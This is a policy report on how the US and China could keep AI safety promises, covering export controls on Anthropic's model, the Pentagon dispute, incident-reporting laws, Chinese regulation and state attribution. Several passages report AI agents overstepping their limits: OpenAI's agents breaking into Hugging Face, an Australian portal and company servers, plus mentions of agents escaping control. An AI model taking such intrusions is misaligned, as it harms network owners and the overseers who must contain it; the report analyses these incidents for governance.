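Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule about goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground an odd fit because the letter applied to all foreigners and mentioned no specific military intelligence use.

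Both grounds require an export. A Fable user types a request and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on computers under Anthropic's control. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But the Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown notes that the bill's supporters apparently did not think the department already had this power.

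The department could reply that access lets foreign developers attempt distillation. *Harvard Law Review* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from object code, but the rules do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein suggests a theory more favorable to the government, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build things such as cyberattack tools. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it is a poor reason to block harmless uses, such as a Canadian asking Fable to proofread a letter. He thinks the weights themselves are the clearest fit for export controls. But a control on the weights alone would apply only to the company's foreign staff, not its customers, and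 might keep out some of the researchers who could fix the problem.

No court settled the matter. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The 2018 act also exempts export control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, which limits how anyone can challenge them in court.

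Judging by the published arguments, the government probably stretched the law when it treated remote use as an export. This hardly mattered in June, because Anthropic wanted its product back within weeks and had more to gain from negotiating than from suing. It would matter more if Washington relied on the same power for years to keep a promise to China, because some developer or customer would eventually pursue a lawsuit to the end.

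### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government had already tried to make Anthropic meet its demands earlier that year, this time as a customer. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms barred them from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept one.

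At that meeting, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could sabotage or spy on the armed forces, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Alternatively, he threatened to declare the company essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on wartime supplies, to compel it to provide its services without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March, but he never used the Defense Production Act.

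Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts split over them. On August 27 the California judge struck down the designation made under one of them. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing, though she accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. She also noted that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce its own terms by technical means.

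On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, a broader procurement statute from 2018. The judges voted two to one, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to keep it from doing military work. It held that the company's motives did not matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the statute as covering deliberate sabotage rather than a supplier's open insistence on its contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

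In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

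Even if the September ruling stands, it establishes only that the Pentagon can exclude a company from military work. The government failed to make Anthropic sign. No court has considered whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to supply a model on the government's terms.

### What Washington cannot require

Ten days before the export order, Trump had signed a much softer executive order. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides which models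 are capable enough at hacking to be covered. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it authorizes no mandatory license or approval for releasing a model. Lutnick therefore needed a different legal authority when he demanded a license later that month.

CAISI's agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI are voluntary too, and CAISI cannot block a release. According to Asia Society, officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publishing its evaluations while agencies implemented the executive order. Kessler told Congress that companies which ignored the voluntary process would face "tools at our disposal". That threat may well work, but a company can avoid those tools by cooperating before a release and saying nothing about what happens afterward.

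The detailed framework for the voluntary reviews does little to fill this gap. The White House showed it to selected companies in early August and would not let them photograph it. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, it has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The text is unpublished, so it might contain a private reporting channel that Axios' sources did not mention. European law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, so an American company could have to report an incident to European regulators but not to the US government.

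States have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which the other two laws do not.

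Companies owe these duties to the states. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with the federal government but does not have to. New York assigns the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Neither agency has a role in the incident channel with Beijing, and a report could take 15 days to reach the California office, which would then decide whether to forward it to the federal government.

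The definitions also leave gaps. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a sharply higher risk of catastrophe, and Axios reports that the state laws do not cover the Hugging Face break-in. An intrusion into a Chinese ministry that hurt nobody might not be covered either, even though Beijing would want to know about it.

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. It issued an executive order on overriding them in December 2025, as the law firm Lathrop GPM explains, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes a bipartisan draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily suspend certain state laws. Replacing several state reporting duties with one federal duty would make the incident-notice promise easier to carry out. But if Congress suspended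 the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, Washington would lose even its second-hand access to the facts.

### Stopping a company, learning from it and binding it

Officials need to know very little to stop a product. Lutnick only had to send Anthropic a letter it could not risk ignoring, and the company had to work out how to comply. Getting information from a company takes more preparation. The government has to define an incident, set a reporting deadline, name an office to take reports at any hour, and find a way to detect incidents that companies don't report.

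One objection is that the power to stop products gives companies a reason to talk. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity is evidence for this, as are Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary disclosures about cryptography. But the same power can also discourage reports, because Amazon's findings led to a worldwide shutdown, and a company that expects that result may hesitate to tell officials about a flaw in its own model. Unlike an improvised letter, a law could protect prompt and honest reports from punishment, which would reduce the problem.

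Binding companies for years is even harder, because presidents can cancel their predecessors' orders. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their training and testing of powerful models. Trump revoked it about 15 months later, in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. In May 2025 his administration dropped a Biden rule that would have put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The chemical weapons law, by contrast, has remained in force through every change of president since 1998.

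The largest developers have asked for a statute, which suggests they would accept one. In June OpenAI proposed mandatory testing by CAISI before the release of the most powerful models, along with independent audits, according to The Decoder. The same month Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues for a federal power to shut models down. The new Congress that meets in January 2027 could pass such a law, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

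The Constitution would affect how Congress writes the law more than whether it can pass one. Inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a company's offices without consent, and Congress could provide for warrants as it did in the chemical weapons law. Trade secrets are property, so the government might owe a developer compensation if it obtained the developer's secrets under a promise of confidentiality and then gave them to the Chinese government. A notice limited to what happened, when and to whom would avoid most of this problem.

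The First Amendment is a greater obstacle to restrictions on publishing weights. In the 1990s the government required licenses to export encryption software, and federal appeals judges concluded that the source code was protected speech. The argument is weaker for weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads, but courts have not settled the question. The August ruling against the Pentagon also bars officials from using a safety power to punish a company for criticizing them.

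### Government ownership

If private ownership makes promises difficult to carry out, the government could buy or seize the AI companies. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the United States would bring the leading developers into a national project before the end of the decade. Later that year the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China recommended a program to build human-level AI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, but it had in mind long-term contracts with companies rather than government ownership.

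Government ownership would put the people who run the models in a chain of command. An engineer who saw an AI agent escape its limits would report to an official, so the president could promise Beijing prompt notice of such incidents on much the same basis as Nixon promised Moscow notice of nuclear accidents in 1971. The government could also guard the model weights as it guards warheads, and it would no longer have to bargain with a company over military uses.

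A president could not take over the AI companies alone. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Even if Congress authorized a takeover, the government would owe the owners fair compensation, which for the leading developers would probably run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A small stake would cost less but would not give the government control. In 2025, for example, it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel without getting a seat on the board.

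Government ownership would also solve less than its supporters hope. The government owned the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant and still needed a search warrant to learn what its contractor was doing there. If a nationalized laboratory kept selling its model to the public, officials would have to screen the same millions of customers that companies screen now. If it stopped selling, private and foreign developers would take over the market. Chinese leaders might also see a state takeover as preparation for a race, a main argument of *The Manhattan Trap*. And a government that directly controlled the most capable models could use them against its own citizens, with no supplier able to refuse.

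These objections seem decisive for any promise that an ordinary law could carry out. Congress can require incident reports without owning the company that files them, just as it requires airlines to report accidents. The case for ownership is stronger if future models become too dangerous for anyone to sell, but then the two governments would need limits on the technology itself, not just a risk-reduction commitment.

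### The three promises under American law

The United States could carry out the nuclear-control promise without passing a law to implement it. The president commands the nuclear forces, and since late 2024 a defense statute has made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The Anthropic dispute does not change this. A supplier's ban on autonomous weapons might have been an extra safeguard, but Anthropic could not see whether the military was following the ban or enforce it, so the promise always depended on the armed forces' own rules. A later president could change those rules, and Congress could make that harder by turning the policy into a prohibition.

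The president could offer only part of the incident-notice promise that Beijing would expect. He could promise to pass on what federal agencies know. Anthropic has agreed to report malicious activity, and officials could ask the other companies that work with CAISI for similar terms. But a developer without such an agreement would have no duty to report. A 2022 law on cyber incidents helps little, because it covers operators of critical infrastructure that suffer attacks, not developers whose models carry them out. A short statute could fix most of this by setting one definition of an incident, one reporting deadline and one federal office to receive reports, and by authorizing that office to tell China the basic facts.

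The access promise has the weakest support in American law. Export controls apply to foreigners, so they cannot keep a closed model from an American criminal in the United States. The executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes after the harm. No general federal law requires a developer to protect its weights from theft. Export rules also do not cover software that a company has already published, so the government can act against Fable more easily than against a freely downloadable model with the same abilities.

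A president who made the access promise in December 2026 would therefore have to bargain with each developer and hope that none took him to court. He would also need a danger threshold that both governments could use. The NSA is to set its threshold through a classified process, so Beijing would not know which American models the promise covered unless Washington disclosed part of it or the two governments agreed on another test.

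## How China could carry out a promise about its AI companies

The Chinese government has more power over its AI companies than the US government has over American ones, but it has used that power mostly to keep technology and skilled people in China. Its latest draft rules would let companies publish their models' weights with little delay. This gives some reason to doubt the common view in Washington that Beijing can simply order its AI companies to do what it has promised. If that view is right, China would find the incident-notice and access promises much easier to keep than the United States would, since an American president would have to bargain with each developer.

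### Powers over companies

Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to register the service, and in most cases pass a security assessment first. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system. No American law requires such registration or assessment. Chinese developers must show that their models will not produce prohibited content, which ranges from incitement against the state to discrimination.

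Sheehan notes that the early rules were meant to protect Beijing's control of information online. Regulators have since applied the same tools to companion chatbots and AI-generated content, and are developing safeguards for agents. He thinks they did this without dramatically slowing innovation. However, the 2023 rules do not cover models not offered to the public, so a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it.

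Beijing also controls foreign deals. In April 2026 the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. Companies also need the securities regulator's clearance to sell shares abroad or in Hong Kong. Z.ai and MiniMax obtained it before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

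Some controls apply to people and equipment. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes a rule requiring AI specialists at private firms to get approval before travelling abroad. In an earlier, informal version, DeepSeek's parent company held some executives' passports. In May, specialists in the DigiChina forum noted that Beijing was holding up purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, even though Washington had approved them and China's top AI firms wanted the chips. This is good evidence that the government can override the companies' commercial interests.

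The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Officials also expect companies to report security problems quickly. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told the volunteers who maintained it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, saying the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

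Chinese companies must also accommodate Communist Party organizations. A state-backed investor has held 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021 and has a seat on its board. It is hard to tell how much these internal channels matter, because a party secretary's advice to an executive rarely leaves a public record.

Most of these powers let officials stop something, such as a sale, a trip or a purchase of chips. The incident-notice and access promises would also need somebody to routinely test models, decide which are too dangerous and pass on reports of accidents.

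### Who would give the order

Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side in the September talks, oversees finance and trade negotiations. According to Asia Society, another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for technology policy, and Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, sits above the CAC. The commerce and foreign ministries can negotiate with Washington, but neither can direct the armed forces, the security services or the economic planners.

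China also lacks a close counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), announced around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. It has prominent supporters, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, but does not test models itself. Several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is under US export restrictions, which would make it awkward for American officials to work with.

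China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing it has to an official list of frontier dangers. The national cybersecurity standards committee issued it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The second version covers loss of control over AI and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also introduces grades of risk, which Asia Society suggests as a natural starting point for technical talks. But the framework is guidance, so a company that exceeds some grade of risk has no legal duty to stop.

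Chinese testing bodies appear to lack the ties to security agencies that would let them test models under classified conditions, as the American nuclear agency does with Anthropic's. If the two governments agreed on a danger level for the access promise, Beijing would first have to decide who would test whether a model had reached it.

Local governments also make such a promise harder to carry out because they invest in AI companies. In March 2025 alone, investment arms of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai, then called Zhipu. A city with a stake in a developer has a reason to argue on the company's behalf when a central government rule would delay a product. Companies can resist too. Asia Society reports that when the National Data Administration first tried to inventory corporate data, it met resistance from firms that wanted to protect valuable assets.

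These divisions would probably delay China in carrying out a promise, but not prevent it, because Xi can settle a dispute between ministries if he cares enough about the result. Building a capable testing agency would take longer than issuing an order.

### Plans to limit foreign access

In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Officials discussed limits on both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. They also considered making leaks or theft of AI technology a national security offense and restricting who could fund start-ups. This account comes from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, which cites three unnamed people familiar with the talks.

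A group of Chinese legal experts had proposed something similar in May, according to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a form, while more advanced technology would face a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or restricted to use within China. This scheme would nearly fulfill the access promise for open-weight models, but criminals inside China might still get the restricted ones.

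On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a much milder proposal, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026"). It would add 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies cannot export or need a license to export. In an interview published the same day, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that China would, for example, ban exports of AI tools that generate and mutate malicious code and require a license for tools that help find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the ban would cover models trained on key sensitive national data and agents that serve national defense.

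The exceptions are broad. Foreigners could still use a Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface. A company that wanted to publish a model's weights would get a license almost automatically, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, notes that these exceptions could let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. The ministry had consulted leading companies before publishing the draft, which may help explain the exceptions.

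While the draft is pending, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The notice describes registration as supplying information, but the announcement makes it sound more like getting permission. Public comments closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December.

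The spokesperson justified the controls partly by saying that "non-state actors" might obtain AI tools for attacking critical systems, a danger the access promise also addresses. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that same month that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks on unpatched copies of Firefox, was available to download. The new controls would not apply to weights already public. They might cover a successor if officials treated a general-purpose model as a hacking tool, but a nearly automatic license for open release suggests that officials would rarely do so.

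Beijing has strong reasons to keep the exceptions. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the congressional commission on US–China economic and security relations, describes a cycle in which cheap open models attract users, whose work improves the models, which then attract more users. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* points out that curbs could undermine Beijing's case that its models help poorer countries develop. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that government support contributed substantially to the success of China's open models but warns that this support may not continue. A serious attack using a Chinese model, especially an attack on China itself, could lead Beijing to reconsider.

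### Commercial developers and the military

China's policy of military–civil fusion encourages the armed forces to use technology from companies and universities. According to Asia Society, the military has run rapid response groups since 2018 in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an to look for useful commercial technology and connect its makers with military users.

Public notices show that many private firms win AI-related contracts from the Chinese military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of such contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense groups and established research institutes were among the largest winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, many of them founded since 2010. The data exclude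 secret contracts, so the state-owned groups' real share may well be larger.

The contracts do not show that the leading AI developers work closely with the military. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and cited more than 150 references to the company in military procurement records. Some of those references may mean only that a military supplier planned to use DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. Chinese military researchers had earlier built a tool on an open model from Meta without Meta's approval, so military use of an open model does not by itself show that its developer works with the military.

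Washington has nonetheless treated some Chinese developers as part of China's military effort. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, saying the company helped modernize China's armed forces, which Zhipu disputed. Chinese analysts can point to similar American ties. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Asia Society observes that Washington's close cooperation with American AI companies reinforces Beijing's perception that the leading developers are becoming part of the US national security state.

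Both readings are partly true, but the companies' interests often differ from their governments'. Anthropic went to court against the Pentagon, and Chinese firms wanted chips that Beijing held up. After an accident, Chinese officials who thought that OpenAI acted for Washington would be more likely to mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, and American officials could make the same mistake about an agent built on a DeepSeek model.

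### The fentanyl precedent

China has already made promises to the United States about dangerous goods that private companies produce, including the synthetic opioid fentanyl. In the 2010s, Chinese sellers mailed much of it directly to American buyers. Beijing had banned 25 fentanyl-family drugs one at a time, but chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell a version that was still legal.

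In December 2018, at a dinner with Trump in Buenos Aires, Xi agreed to control the whole family of fentanyl drugs. The Chinese government announced the order on April 1, 2019, and it took effect a month later. China turned the promise into law in five months, much less time than the United States needed for its chemical weapons law. In November 2019, a court in Hebei province sentenced nine people in a case that Chinese and American investigators had worked on together.

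China kept its promise about finished fentanyl, and direct shipments from China to the United States nearly stopped. Chinese suppliers instead sold precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug, to criminal groups in Mexico, and fentanyl still reached American users. Many of these precursors were legal in China and had other uses. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022.

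According to American prosecutors, Amarvel Biotech, a company in Wuhan, openly advertised precursors online and offered to disguise them in packages for dog food and motor oil. Undercover American agents bought some. China's government condemned the arrests that followed as entrapment, and in January 2025 a New York jury convicted two of the company's employees. China has a vast number of chemical makers and traders, and local officials value the jobs and taxes they provide, so even a sincere order from Beijing would be hard to enforce everywhere.

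Cooperation also rose and fell with the wider relationship:

| Date | Relations between the two governments | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | Suspended cooperation against drugs |
| November 2023 to September 2024 | Biden and Xi met in California, and Washington lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police laboratory | Resumed cooperation and put controls on three precursors |
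| February to July 2025 | Trump imposed tariffs over fentanyl, reaching 20 percent | Rejected the blame, but put controls on two more precursors |
| October to November 2025 | Trump halved the tariffs after meeting Xi in South Korea | Required licenses to ship 13 chemicals to North America |
| September 2026 | Xi made a state visit to Washington | Put export controls on two more chemicals |

A UN commission voted to control the three precursors in March 2022, about two and a half years before China's controls took effect. Weak state power doesn't easily explain the delay, since Beijing had regulated the entire fentanyl family within months when it wanted better relations with the United States.

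Chinese action may eventually have had a large effect. American overdose deaths fell sharply after 2023. In January 2026, Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues argued in *Science* that a fentanyl shortage helped cause the fall, and that Chinese measures against precursors might have contributed to the shortage. Deaths fell in Canada at about the same time, which a shortage explains better than American policy alone does. But China's contribution is difficult to separate from other causes.

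AI differs from fentanyl in ways that would make a Chinese promise easier to keep in some respects and harder in others. Only a few Chinese companies can train a frontier model, so the government would have far fewer producers to supervise. It also has more reason to act, because hackers can use a Chinese model against Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones, while China has no large fentanyl problem of its own. But a single release of a model's weights can permanently supply everyone who wants them, whereas stopping a shipment of fentanyl chemicals keeps it from its buyer even if others get through.

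The 2019 order also suggests how to define a dangerous model. Banning models by name would be like the old bans on single drugs, because a developer could release a slightly different version under a new name. Regulating what a model can do would be more like the 2019 order, which covered a whole family of drugs. Users could still combine several weaker models or add hacking tools to a permitted one, much as the drug trade turned to unregulated chemicals.

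### What Chinese officials and scholars want

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. The conference chair's statement called for cooperation against terrorists, extremists and criminal networks that misuse AI. These positions are compatible with all three sample promises, but they don't commit China to a particular rule.

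Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua University scholar who has taken part in Track II talks, offers a more detailed agenda in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising subject for early cooperation. She suggests that the two governments identify kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For accidents, she would first have each government name emergency contacts in its relevant agencies. She also criticizes Beijing for not publicly stating its own aims for the talks, which has left Washington to shape much of the agenda.

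After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry called such proposals a double standard. The demand for equal limits on both countries' models reflects the same concern about unequal treatment.

The evidence that Beijing considers American companies under-regulated is mostly second-hand, including Scott Singer's account of its concerns. The complaint would still be reasonable, because Chinese developers have to register their public services, while American developers have no federal duty to report incidents and can decline a review before release. But China's rules mainly cover the content a model produces for its users, so they offer limited reassurance about what an agent might do to a foreign computer network.

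Mythos made Chinese concerns more concrete. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued in the DigiChina forum that Beijing fears American companies will develop powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them and leave its networks exposed. Some Chinese researchers say they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it. American officials can easily take this as a request for sensitive technology. Sharing test results would be easier than sharing access, but each side would have to trust the other's tests.

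The same rules would affect the two countries differently. A rule against publishing dangerous model weights would burden China more, while a rule requiring government approval for closed models would fall mainly on American companies. To get China to accept the first rule, the United States will probably need to offer something like the second, which would require an act of Congress.

### The three promises in the Chinese system

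The nuclear-control promise requires little of Chinese companies because the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the nuclear forces and could carry out the promise by internal order. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, argues in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries divide nuclear operations into steps, identify the risks of AI at each step and agree on red lines.

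That would make the promise more precise, because AI could influence a launch decision without making it. The Pentagon believes China is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. Commanders would then have only minutes to decide, and might depend heavily on software that interprets radar and satellite data. Some of that software could come from private contractors. Outsiders could not check how much commanders relied on it. China also has no public equivalent of the American statute on human action in nuclear decisions.

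The Chinese government is more likely than the US government to learn the facts it would need to keep the incident-notice promise, but it may be less willing to share them. Since November 2025, operators of Chinese networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. These rules focus on harm to networks in China, so they may not cover a Chinese AI agent that damages a foreign network. Officials could still demand the records from the agent's developer, and the company would have to comply.

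The internet regulator, the police or the security services would then have to pass the information to whoever runs the incident channel, and each agency might have reasons to keep it secret. An accident could embarrass a favored company or reveal a flaw that Chinese intelligence wanted to exploit. Beijing could reduce the delay by giving one office the authority to collect reports and send Washington a basic notice without asking every agency first. The fentanyl record suggests that Beijing might also stop answering during a dispute over Taiwan or trade, when a warning would matter most. An agreement could require notices to continue during such disputes, but China could still break it.

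China is in some ways better placed than the United States to carry out the access promise. It has no equivalent of the First Amendment to protect a company that wants to publish its weights, and online services must already verify the identities of users in China. The government could adopt the legal experts' proposal and require a security review before a company openly releases any powerful model. It would need a competent testing body and a way to stop companies from moving abroad, as Manus did.

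So far Beijing has chosen not to do this. The October draft would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through the companies' own services and would make open release quick and easy. Chinese leaders evidently think the benefits of spreading their models outweigh the danger, at least given the models' current abilities. They might agree to a narrow rule for future models with exceptional hacking or biological abilities, particularly if American developers accepted a comparable one.

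## Keeping the promise when a company's system causes the harm

A government can pass every law that a promise requires, and a company's system can still do harm abroad. In 2026 OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and an American company's servers, and took over a German website. None of the victims was Chinese, but if one had been, Beijing would have had to decide whether to blame OpenAI or the United States, probably before it knew much about what had happened.

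### When a company's act counts as the state's own

Lawyers call this problem attribution, which means treating an act as the act of a state. They usually start from a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely. A private company's conduct is normally its own, with exceptions that include these:

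| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any organ of the state, such as a ministry or an army | A military unit's AI agent breaks into a foreign network |
| 5 | A company that the law empowers to use governmental authority, while it is using it | A firm that runs border checks for a government wrongly detains travelers on a model's advice |
| 8 | Anyone acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | An intelligence service hires a company to attack a foreign network with AI agents |
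| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government declares a company's accidental intrusion justified and tells it to carry on |

The International Court of Justice has interpreted "control" narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had paid, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make the rebels' abuses acts of the United States. The United States would have had to control the particular operations in which the abuses took place. By that test, neither a Pentagon contract with OpenAI nor a city government's investment in Z.ai makes the company's accidents acts of the state. According to the Commission's commentary, even full state ownership is not enough by itself.

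States are responsible for the acts of their own agencies and officials, even when an official exceeds his orders. If a federal laboratory had been testing the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, the attack would have counted as an act of the United States, even though nobody in the government intended it. Bringing the AI companies into government would therefore give Washington more control over them but also make it responsible for more of their mistakes.

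A state that has suffered a wrongful act by another state may take countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation, to make the other state stop. If a foreign company caused the harm, the victim state may take countermeasures only if the company's government was also at fault.

### The duty to prevent harm

A government can be at fault for a private act that it failed to prevent. The duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop private actors on its territory from harming other states.

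The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration with the United States, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay damages, and the tribunal set operating rules for the smelter, including a requirement to record its emissions with instruments. Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage before the arbitration began, which makes the case a weaker precedent.

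The main issue in the Corfu Channel case was whether Albania knew about mines in its waters. Two British destroyers struck them in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who laid the mines, but it decided in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships. Because Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory, the court let it rely on circumstantial evidence. A government whose companies hold all the records of an AI accident is in a position rather like Albania's.

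In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained about mills that foreign companies were building on the Uruguayan side of a shared river. The court said in 2010 that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and to enforce them against private operators with some vigilance. It found that Uruguay had broken a treaty by authorizing the mills without first notifying Argentina through their joint river commission, although it did not find that Uruguay had polluted the river. A state can therefore breach a duty to notify even if it causes no damage.

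It is uncertain how far this law applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of experts that included Americans and Chinese agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts by computer. But the group called this a voluntary norm, and the United States has said that it does not see enough state practice to make due diligence a general legal obligation. Governments also disagree about whether an intrusion that causes no damage violates another country's sovereignty. An explicit promise would avoid both disputes, at least between the two countries that made it.

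### The rule for outer space

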